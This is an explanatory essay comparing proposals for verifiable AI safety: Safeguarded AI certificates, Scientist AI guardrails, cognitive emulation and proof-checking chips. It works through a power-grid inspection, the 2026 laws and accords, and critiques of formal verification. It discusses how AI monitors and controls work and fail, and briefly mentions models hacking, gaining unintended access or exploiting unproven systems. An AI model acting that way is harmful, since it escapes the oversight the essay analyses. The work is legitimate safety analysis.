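For example, suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, and its specification needs an upper limit on the yearly chance of a flood. A higher limit lets the system store more water for farmers but puts the town below in more danger. At a limit of r in 10,000, the agreement is worth r points to the farmers and 10 − r points to the town. Without an agreement, both sides get zero. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, sets the limit where the product of the two gains is largest. Here the product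 is r × (10 − r), which is largest when r = 5, so the limit is 5 in 10,000.

Now suppose the farmers find another source of water, worth 4 points to them if the talks fail. Their gain from an agreement falls to r − 4, and the rule gives 7 in 10,000. The town has to accept a higher chance of a flood because the farmers now lose less if the talks fail. The calculation can't determine whether that is fair, so people would have to decide this before adopting the rule.

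Regulators also have to accept the proofs. A company may not want to show its code to an inspector, so Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The company could use one to show that its program meets the specification while keeping the code secret. As with any proof, regulators would still have to confirm that it applies to the program in use, and they would need staff who can judge whether the specification is adequate.

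### Chips that run only proved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed enforcing proofs much more strictly, by building the check into computer chips. A hospital's chips, for example, might enforce the rule that no program may send patients' records outside the building.

1. An AI system writes a scheduling program, together with a proof that the program never sends records outside.
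2. The chip checks the proof. This is the easy part, since one existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code.
3. If the proof is valid, the chip runs the program. If the proof has a gap, or there is no proof, it doesn't.
4. If someone opens the chip to disable the checker, sensors detect the tampering and the chip erases its cryptographic keys.
5. To change the rule, the hospital has to follow a fixed procedure, such as a vote, which secure hardware also enforces.

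Tegmark and Omohundro call a rule that hardware enforces in this way a provable contract. They want provable contracts in DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories too. A terrorist trying to design and release a virus would then face several independent checks, starting with the chips that run the design software.

Governments would make the checks compulsory. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy experts that a medicine meets certain standards before selling it. Under their plan, every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that the hardware runs only programs with a proof of compliance. The comparison is loose because drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials on a few thousand patients rather than requiring proof.

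The mandate would be extremely disruptive today because the chips could not run the leading models of 2026, which are still neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify easily. They expect AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that performs just as well, since a network's great advantage is in learning rather than in running. But nobody has converted a leading model in this way.

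The checks also need chips that nobody can tamper with. Tegmark and Omohundro list several unsolved problems, including how to detect every physically possible attack and how far a real chip can depart from its mathematical description. They also note that attackers could exploit the feature that makes chips self-destruct when they detect tampering. Someone who wanted to shut down a hospital's computers would only have to trigger that detection. Millions of powerful chips without any checker are already in use.

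They argue that these burdens are worth accepting because provable safety is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. A powerful AI might well find that way, and would use it if it were malicious.

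The argument is too strong, because it would also condemn encryption. Nobody can prove that an intruder without the key will never get in, since the intruder might guess it. With a 256-bit key, the chance of guessing right is about one in 10⁷⁷, so even a superintelligent AI could not realistically get in by guessing. Provable contracts also rely on cryptography, so their guarantees would have to allow a very small probability of failure and assume that no AI will find a shortcut. Mathematicians have not proved that assumption for the systems in common use, so new discoveries could overturn it. In December 2026, the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

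The plan also lets whoever controls the procedure for changing the rules decide what every powerful computer may run. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest precisely defined voting procedures and warn that companies may capture the governments meant to regulate them. A country that makes its own chips could leave out the checker, so China's chip-making efforts are as much a problem for this plan as for Dalrymple's.

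### The law in December 2026

None of the main rules in place in December 2026 requires developers to use a particular architecture or to prove that the probability of catastrophe is below a stated limit.

| Measure | Legally binding? | What it involves | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Normally covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
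| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | Yes, but not yet in effect | Manage risks and test the system before selling it | Test thresholds, which the Act leaves open |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| White House accord | No | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No limit on risk |
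| US–China dialogue | Places no duties on developers | Governments discuss risks and alert each other to incidents | None |

The number of operations used to train a model determines whether a law covers it, not how safe it has to be. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses come closest to a quantitative safety standard. Developers will have to test systems intended for those uses against "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. But the Act doesn't say what the thresholds should be, and passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than a proof.

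Under California's law, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This gives some legal force to promises like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised controls that stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Each company would also have an outside auditor, a committee of independent board members and a team to make sure the controls work. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments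 In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

CNA reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has an auditor, but it is much harder to say what the auditor should look for, because the accord doesn't specify how often a control may fail. A company could use LawZero's guardrail as one of its controls, but it could equally use another copy of the model being monitored.

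Existing liability law may matter more than the accord. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether the government can use it against AI companies, according to Baker Botts. The task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. Bengio also mentions liability as a way to make safety profitable. If an agent's mistakes cost a company £5 million a year in damages, and a guardrail that cost £2 million prevented half of them, the company would save £500,000 by installing it, even if no law required guardrails. But liability works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

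Talks between the United States and China are at an early stage. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not even use the same name for the dialogue. Washington calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while Beijing calls it a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

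Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Nobody could verify either commitment without a definition of involvement or control. For example, a soldier who approves a target every two seconds is formally involved in the decision but has little time to assess it.

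Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule shows that a government can control access to computing power. But MAGIC and compulsory proof-checking would require the two countries, which now disagree about such controls, to enforce them together.

### Whether a working demonstration would change minds

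Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments avoid regulating AI partly because they fear giving a rival an advantage. If someone showed that AI could be both safe and competitive, he argued, a government could more easily require developers to convince independent scientists that their systems are safe. Even without regulation, companies might adopt a method that offered both, since it would be to their commercial advantage.

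Whether companies will adopt a guardrail without a law depends on how much it costs and how much customers value it. Suppose two companies each earn £10 billion if both use a guardrail and £8 billion if neither does. If only one uses it, that company earns £6 billion and its cheaper rival earns £12 billion. Each company earns more without the guardrail, whatever the other does, so neither uses it and both earn £8 billion instead of £10 billion. Now suppose a demonstration convinces customers that guarded agents are worth more, which adds £3 billion to the earnings of any company that uses the guardrail. If its rival uses the guardrail, a company earns £13 billion with it and £12 billion without it. If its rival doesn't, the company earns £9 billion with it and £8 billion without it. Both companies will therefore install it without a law. If the demonstration adds only £1 billion, neither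 will, and the government still has to act.

The history of verified software shows that a convincing result doesn't create a market or a law by itself. Most computers still run on unverified kernels, even though the verified kernel seL4 withstood the hackers in the HACMS program. A cheaper and more general demonstration might do better.

Governments have sometimes restricted a product before its alternative was competitive. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of unleaded petrol, which was less competitive than leaded petrol until governments restricted the leaded kind and so gave companies a reason to improve the alternative. If AI follows this pattern, governments that wait for a competitive safe system before regulating could be waiting for something that only regulation would produce.

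Accidents may also persuade governments faster than successes do. The accord's promise about hacking came two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Baker Botts reports that pressure from some federal agencies grew after the summer's breaches. Bengio points to the pandemic as proof that governments can change course quickly when they take a threat seriously. But an accident can make governments willing to act without showing them what to do, and a tested guardrail would at least give them something specific to require.

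A government could also help by saying in advance what it would do if a demonstration succeeded. For example, it could promise to require a guardrail on every AI agent that controls part of a power grid, once independent testers had found one that blocks 99 per cent of a secret set of harmful commands and at most 1 per cent of normal ones. LawZero and its competitors would know what they had to demonstrate, and companies would have a reason to prepare before anyone succeeded.

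## The same five questions put to every agenda

The table lists the answers to the five questions about the bridge sign for each of the three agendas and for the companies' conditions as of late 2026. Safeguarded AI has two rows because its criterion changed.

| Approach | What would someone measure or prove? | Could anyone show failure? | Could anyone show success before deployment? | Who checks, and who can change the criterion? | What must one assume? |
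|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, 2026 | Training rarely produces a Predictor that adds too much risk behind its Guardrail | Partly, by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses | No, because tests can't certify that they are rare | No outside checker yet; the designer names the harm and sets the limits | The posterior recognises the hazards, and training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors |
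| Cognitive emulation, 2023–24 | The system can't do what its engineers have ruled out | Yes, if they list those things in advance | No agreed test | Conjecture named no checker; the user sets the limits | The black-box parts have no hidden abilities |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | The risk in a world model is below an agreed limit | Yes, if the checker rejects the certificate or the model proves wrong | Yes, within the model | Anyone with the files can repeat the check; the people affected should set the limit | The model fits the world, and the specification covers the harms that matter |
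| Safeguarded AI, 2026 | A component has certain properties, such as ignoring unapproved devices | Yes, with a single counterexample | Yes for the component, but not for society's resilience | Anyone with the files can repeat the check; ARIA judges the programme | The hardware works as described, and the specification has no gaps |
| Company conditions, late 2026 | Tests and expert judgement support a claim that the risk is low enough | Yes for a test with a pass mark, rarely for the overall judgement | Only for the behaviour tested | Mostly the company, which can also change the rules | The model behaves in use as it does in tests |

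Only the Safeguarded AI rows have a "yes" in the column about success, and that "yes" applies to a mathematical model or a piece of software. The companies test the AI that customers will use. Giving every approach the same job makes it easier to see how much this difference matters.

### A month with an electricity grid

Suppose an AI proposes new settings for a regional electricity grid every five minutes, and an operator applies them. The region uses 900 megawatts (MW). A local power station supplies part of this, and the rest comes from outside over two lines that can carry 400 MW each. If either line fails, the other must be able to carry all the imported power. Before the AI starts work, the regulator sends an inspector for a month. (The grid and its figures are invented.)

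If the AI is a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the company gives the inspector access to the model and a report on the company's tests. She can connect the model to a grid simulator and count the bad proposals. If it makes 30,000 proposals without a mistake, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would be bad in similar situations. But the AI will make about 105,000 proposals a year, so a rate just under that limit would still mean about ten bad ones. She also has to trust that the model will behave the same way on the real grid and that the company won't replace it with a new version. The company's release conditions hardly help her, because they cover dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, not how well the model runs a grid.

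Under the first version of Safeguarded AI, the developer would also give her a world model and a safety specification, and each proposal could come with its own certificate. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Certifying each proposal avoids this problem because the checker examines the proposed settings, not the network that chose them.

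Suppose the AI proposes to import 380 MW and generate 520 MW locally. The checker confirms that 380 is less than 400 and accepts the proposal. But power lines have less capacity in hot weather. If the limit that evening is 350 MW and one line fails, the other will overload, even though the proof is valid.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers this problem with a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows for everything that could happen and probably for some things that couldn't. Such a model can be accurate without being exact. The engineers might write that each line can carry at least 330 MW in any weather, and that demand will be between 870 and 930 MW. To keep imports at or below 330 MW when demand is 930 MW, the local station must produce at least 600 MW. The checker would now reject the AI's proposal, and the company would have to pay for 80 MW more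 local power. If the station could produce only 580 MW, the AI couldn't certify any proposal.

Given a month, the inspector could compare both ranges with years of records, but she would still have to trust that the next heatwave won't be worse than any in those records. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models are feasible without being too loose to be useful. That seems too harsh for two power lines, but the objection gets stronger as the system grows, because no setting may satisfy thousands of cautious ranges at once.

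Dickson's objection that guarantees may hold only for short periods matters less here, because the AI makes a new proposal every five minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it switches to a safe mode unless it is reapproved. The inspector would have to check that safe mode too, and confirm that the certificates belong to the installed system. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to confirm this, but that still requires trusting the hardware.

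Under the second version of Safeguarded AI, ARIA funds only cybersecurity applications, although Ammann still lists managing energy systems as a possible later use. The developer might instead supply a verified gateway that accepts settings only from the control room. The inspector could rerun the proof and hire hackers to attack the gateway for the rest of the month. She might become confident that outsiders can't send settings to the grid, but she wouldn't learn whether the AI's own settings would overload a line.

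### Inspecting a Predictor or an emulation

If the system is a Scientist AI, the developer gives the inspector the Predictor, its training code and data, the Guardrail's threshold and the definition of the harm H, here a blackout. She can search the code for rewards that depend on what happens on the grid. She can also use the minimal-pair tests that Bengio and colleagues recommend, in which two questions differ in only one respect. One pair might be "The eastern line will overload tonight" and "An engineer said that the eastern line will overload tonight". If the Predictor gives both the same probability even when the engineer is known to exaggerate, it may be confusing facts with claims. She could also compare its forecasts with records that the developer kept out of training, though these may not include any blackouts.

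An inspector would have to take much more on trust about the main safety bound, because Bengio and colleagues accept that neither of its factors, R_shell and C_bad, can be computed directly in practice. If she insisted on a lower limit for added risk, she might even weaken the bound, because more Predictors would then count as dangerous. She must also trust that the developer chose the prior and collected the data neutrally. Otherwise, even the exact posterior could steer people towards harm.

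The definition of H also needs attention. If H were damage from a solar storm, which the Predictor's answers can't affect, no Predictor would count as dangerous, even one that caused blackouts.

On a grid, withholding an answer can be risky. Suppose the local station is producing 520 MW when demand rises to 960 MW, and the Guardrail withholds the next proposal. If the operator keeps the old settings, the region has to import 440 MW. If one of the two lines then fails, the other can't carry that much. The inspector would have to ask for a separate analysis of such cases.

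The developer of a cognitive emulation would give her the program's readable steps, its permissions and a list of its black-box parts. She and a grid engineer could follow fifty proposals from the demand forecast to the final settings, which would be a good way to find mistakes in the reasoning. She could also apply Conjecture's rule of thumb by having the system replace one of the grid's planners in a simulator for the month, but she would learn little about what the black boxes could do in another job.

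### Whether the alternatives are easier to check

The inspector could run the simulator tests on any AI that proposes settings. The alternatives offer extra evidence. A certificate covers every case in its model, including combinations of demand and line failures that she would never think to test. An audit of Scientist AI's training code can rule out one important source of dangerous goals. If developers deliver what they promise, their systems should be easier to check than an ordinary model.

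As of late 2026, the general-purpose model is the only one of these AI systems that an inspector could test. The companies' conditions have also had practical effects, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. None of the three agendas has produced a finished AI system, so none of their criteria has been used to reject one yet.

The companies' main weakness is that, unlike a checker, they can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. If the limit is 330 MW, a checker will reject a proposal to import 380 MW even if the company wants it to pass. The company could change the limit in the model back to 400 MW, but anyone who compared the two versions of the file would notice. Outsiders may have nothing similar to compare when a company decides that its safeguards are "sufficient".

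Ammann argues that proofs also help people who don't trust each other. A regulator can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. If a company bases its assurance on its own tests instead, outsiders can't easily verify it without seeing commercially sensitive data.

### Making a claim smaller

The change in ARIA's criterion made success much easier to check, mostly because ARIA now claims less. In 2024, success on a power grid would have required a believable model of power stations, lines and customers. In 2026, it may require only a correct description of one program and its processor. The method of checking was already available, since the seL4 team had verified a microkernel in 2009.

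ARIA gave other reasons for the change, and a small, true claim can be more useful than a large, untestable one. But people may remember the programme's original aim and mistakenly assume that the new proofs achieve it.

In her post, Ammann responds to Dickson's point about simulating an entire human body. She argues that it would be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could let it into a human cell, by comparing each one with each protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. This calculation is far more manageable, although still beyond current abilities. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It covers only human infection, so a virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass.

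Ammann answers the charge of narrowness by arguing that one method could produce many specific applications, which together would cover a lot. This is plausible for components that engineers can check separately. But proofs about the gateway and the settings would not cover an operator who misreads the screen and types the wrong number.

A safety case has to deal with such gaps, because it covers the whole system in its context. For the grid, the developer would need evidence for at least five claims:

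- The proposed settings obey the safety rule.
- The lines can carry what the model assumes.
- The certificate belongs to the software in the control room.
- The operator applies the settings correctly.
- The fallback is safe when the AI has no acceptable proposal.

A proof certificate supports the first claim, but the others need measurements, inspections and trials with real operators. A developer using Scientist AI would need similar evidence. If something simpler checked its settings, an ordinary model could also be part of a sound safety case, and the developer might not have to prove anything about the model itself.

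### What outside reviewers have compared

Few outsiders have compared these agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, tries to cover the whole field. The reviewers went through every alignment paper on the preprint site arXiv, all the posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links. They call the review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. Two hours is enough to describe an agenda and find its main papers, but not to check a theorem or audit a world model.

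The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also groups agendas by the problems they could address. It lists 24 agendas for the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only 6 for the problem that an AI with a goal has reasons to resist being shut down or changed. These counts could help a funder find neglected problems, but they don't measure how close anyone is to solving them.

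The review isn't fully independent of the agendas either. Its list of problems is based on one that Dalrymple published in 2023, before he launched Safeguarded AI. Tomáš Gavenčiak, who co-wrote the 2026 Scientist AI paper, also has *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* among his posts. Neither connection makes the review wrong, but a comparison of success criteria would be more convincing if people with no stake in any of the agendas had chosen the questions.

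### When a precise number misleads

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that precise criteria help much when they depend on a world model. He says there are substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. He would rather people ask directly what could go wrong, and why they expect that it would or wouldn't, than argue about whether a world model matches reality.

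A very small certified risk can be misleading if the model might leave out something important. Suppose a certificate puts the yearly risk of a blackout at one in a million, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has such a gap, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 501 in a million, so someone who saw only the certificate would think the grid was about 500 times safer than it is. If the company worked for a year to make the certified risk ten times smaller, the overall risk would fall only to about 500 in a million.

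Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but they treat the result as an estimate, usually supported by the record of similar bridges. Ammann replies that simple models can work well and mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber hitting the ball, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the example supports using simple models more than it supports the case for guarantees.

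Ammann's better reply is that people can at least dispute the assumptions they can see. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written set of principles, where it isn't clear how the text will affect the model's behaviour. If a world model includes the assumption that each power line can carry at least 330 MW, an engineer can object that one of them could carry only 310 MW last August. The company can then measure the line and correct the model. If the assumption were hidden in a neural network, the engineer might never know about it.

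This reply is convincing when someone can settle the dispute. Engineers who disagree about a power line can measure it, but researchers who disagree about R_shell may still disagree after years of experiments, unless one of them happens to find many dangerous Predictors. Stating the assumption is still better than hiding it, because readers can then decide how much weight to give the theorem.

Hatfield-Dodds's preferred method and formal modelling also overlap. To model the grid well, engineers first have to ask what could go wrong, and a list of possible failures is useful even if nobody proves anything about it. If they do prove something, they could reduce the risk of misleading people by always giving the probability with its main condition, such as "one in a million, if each line can carry at least 330 MW".
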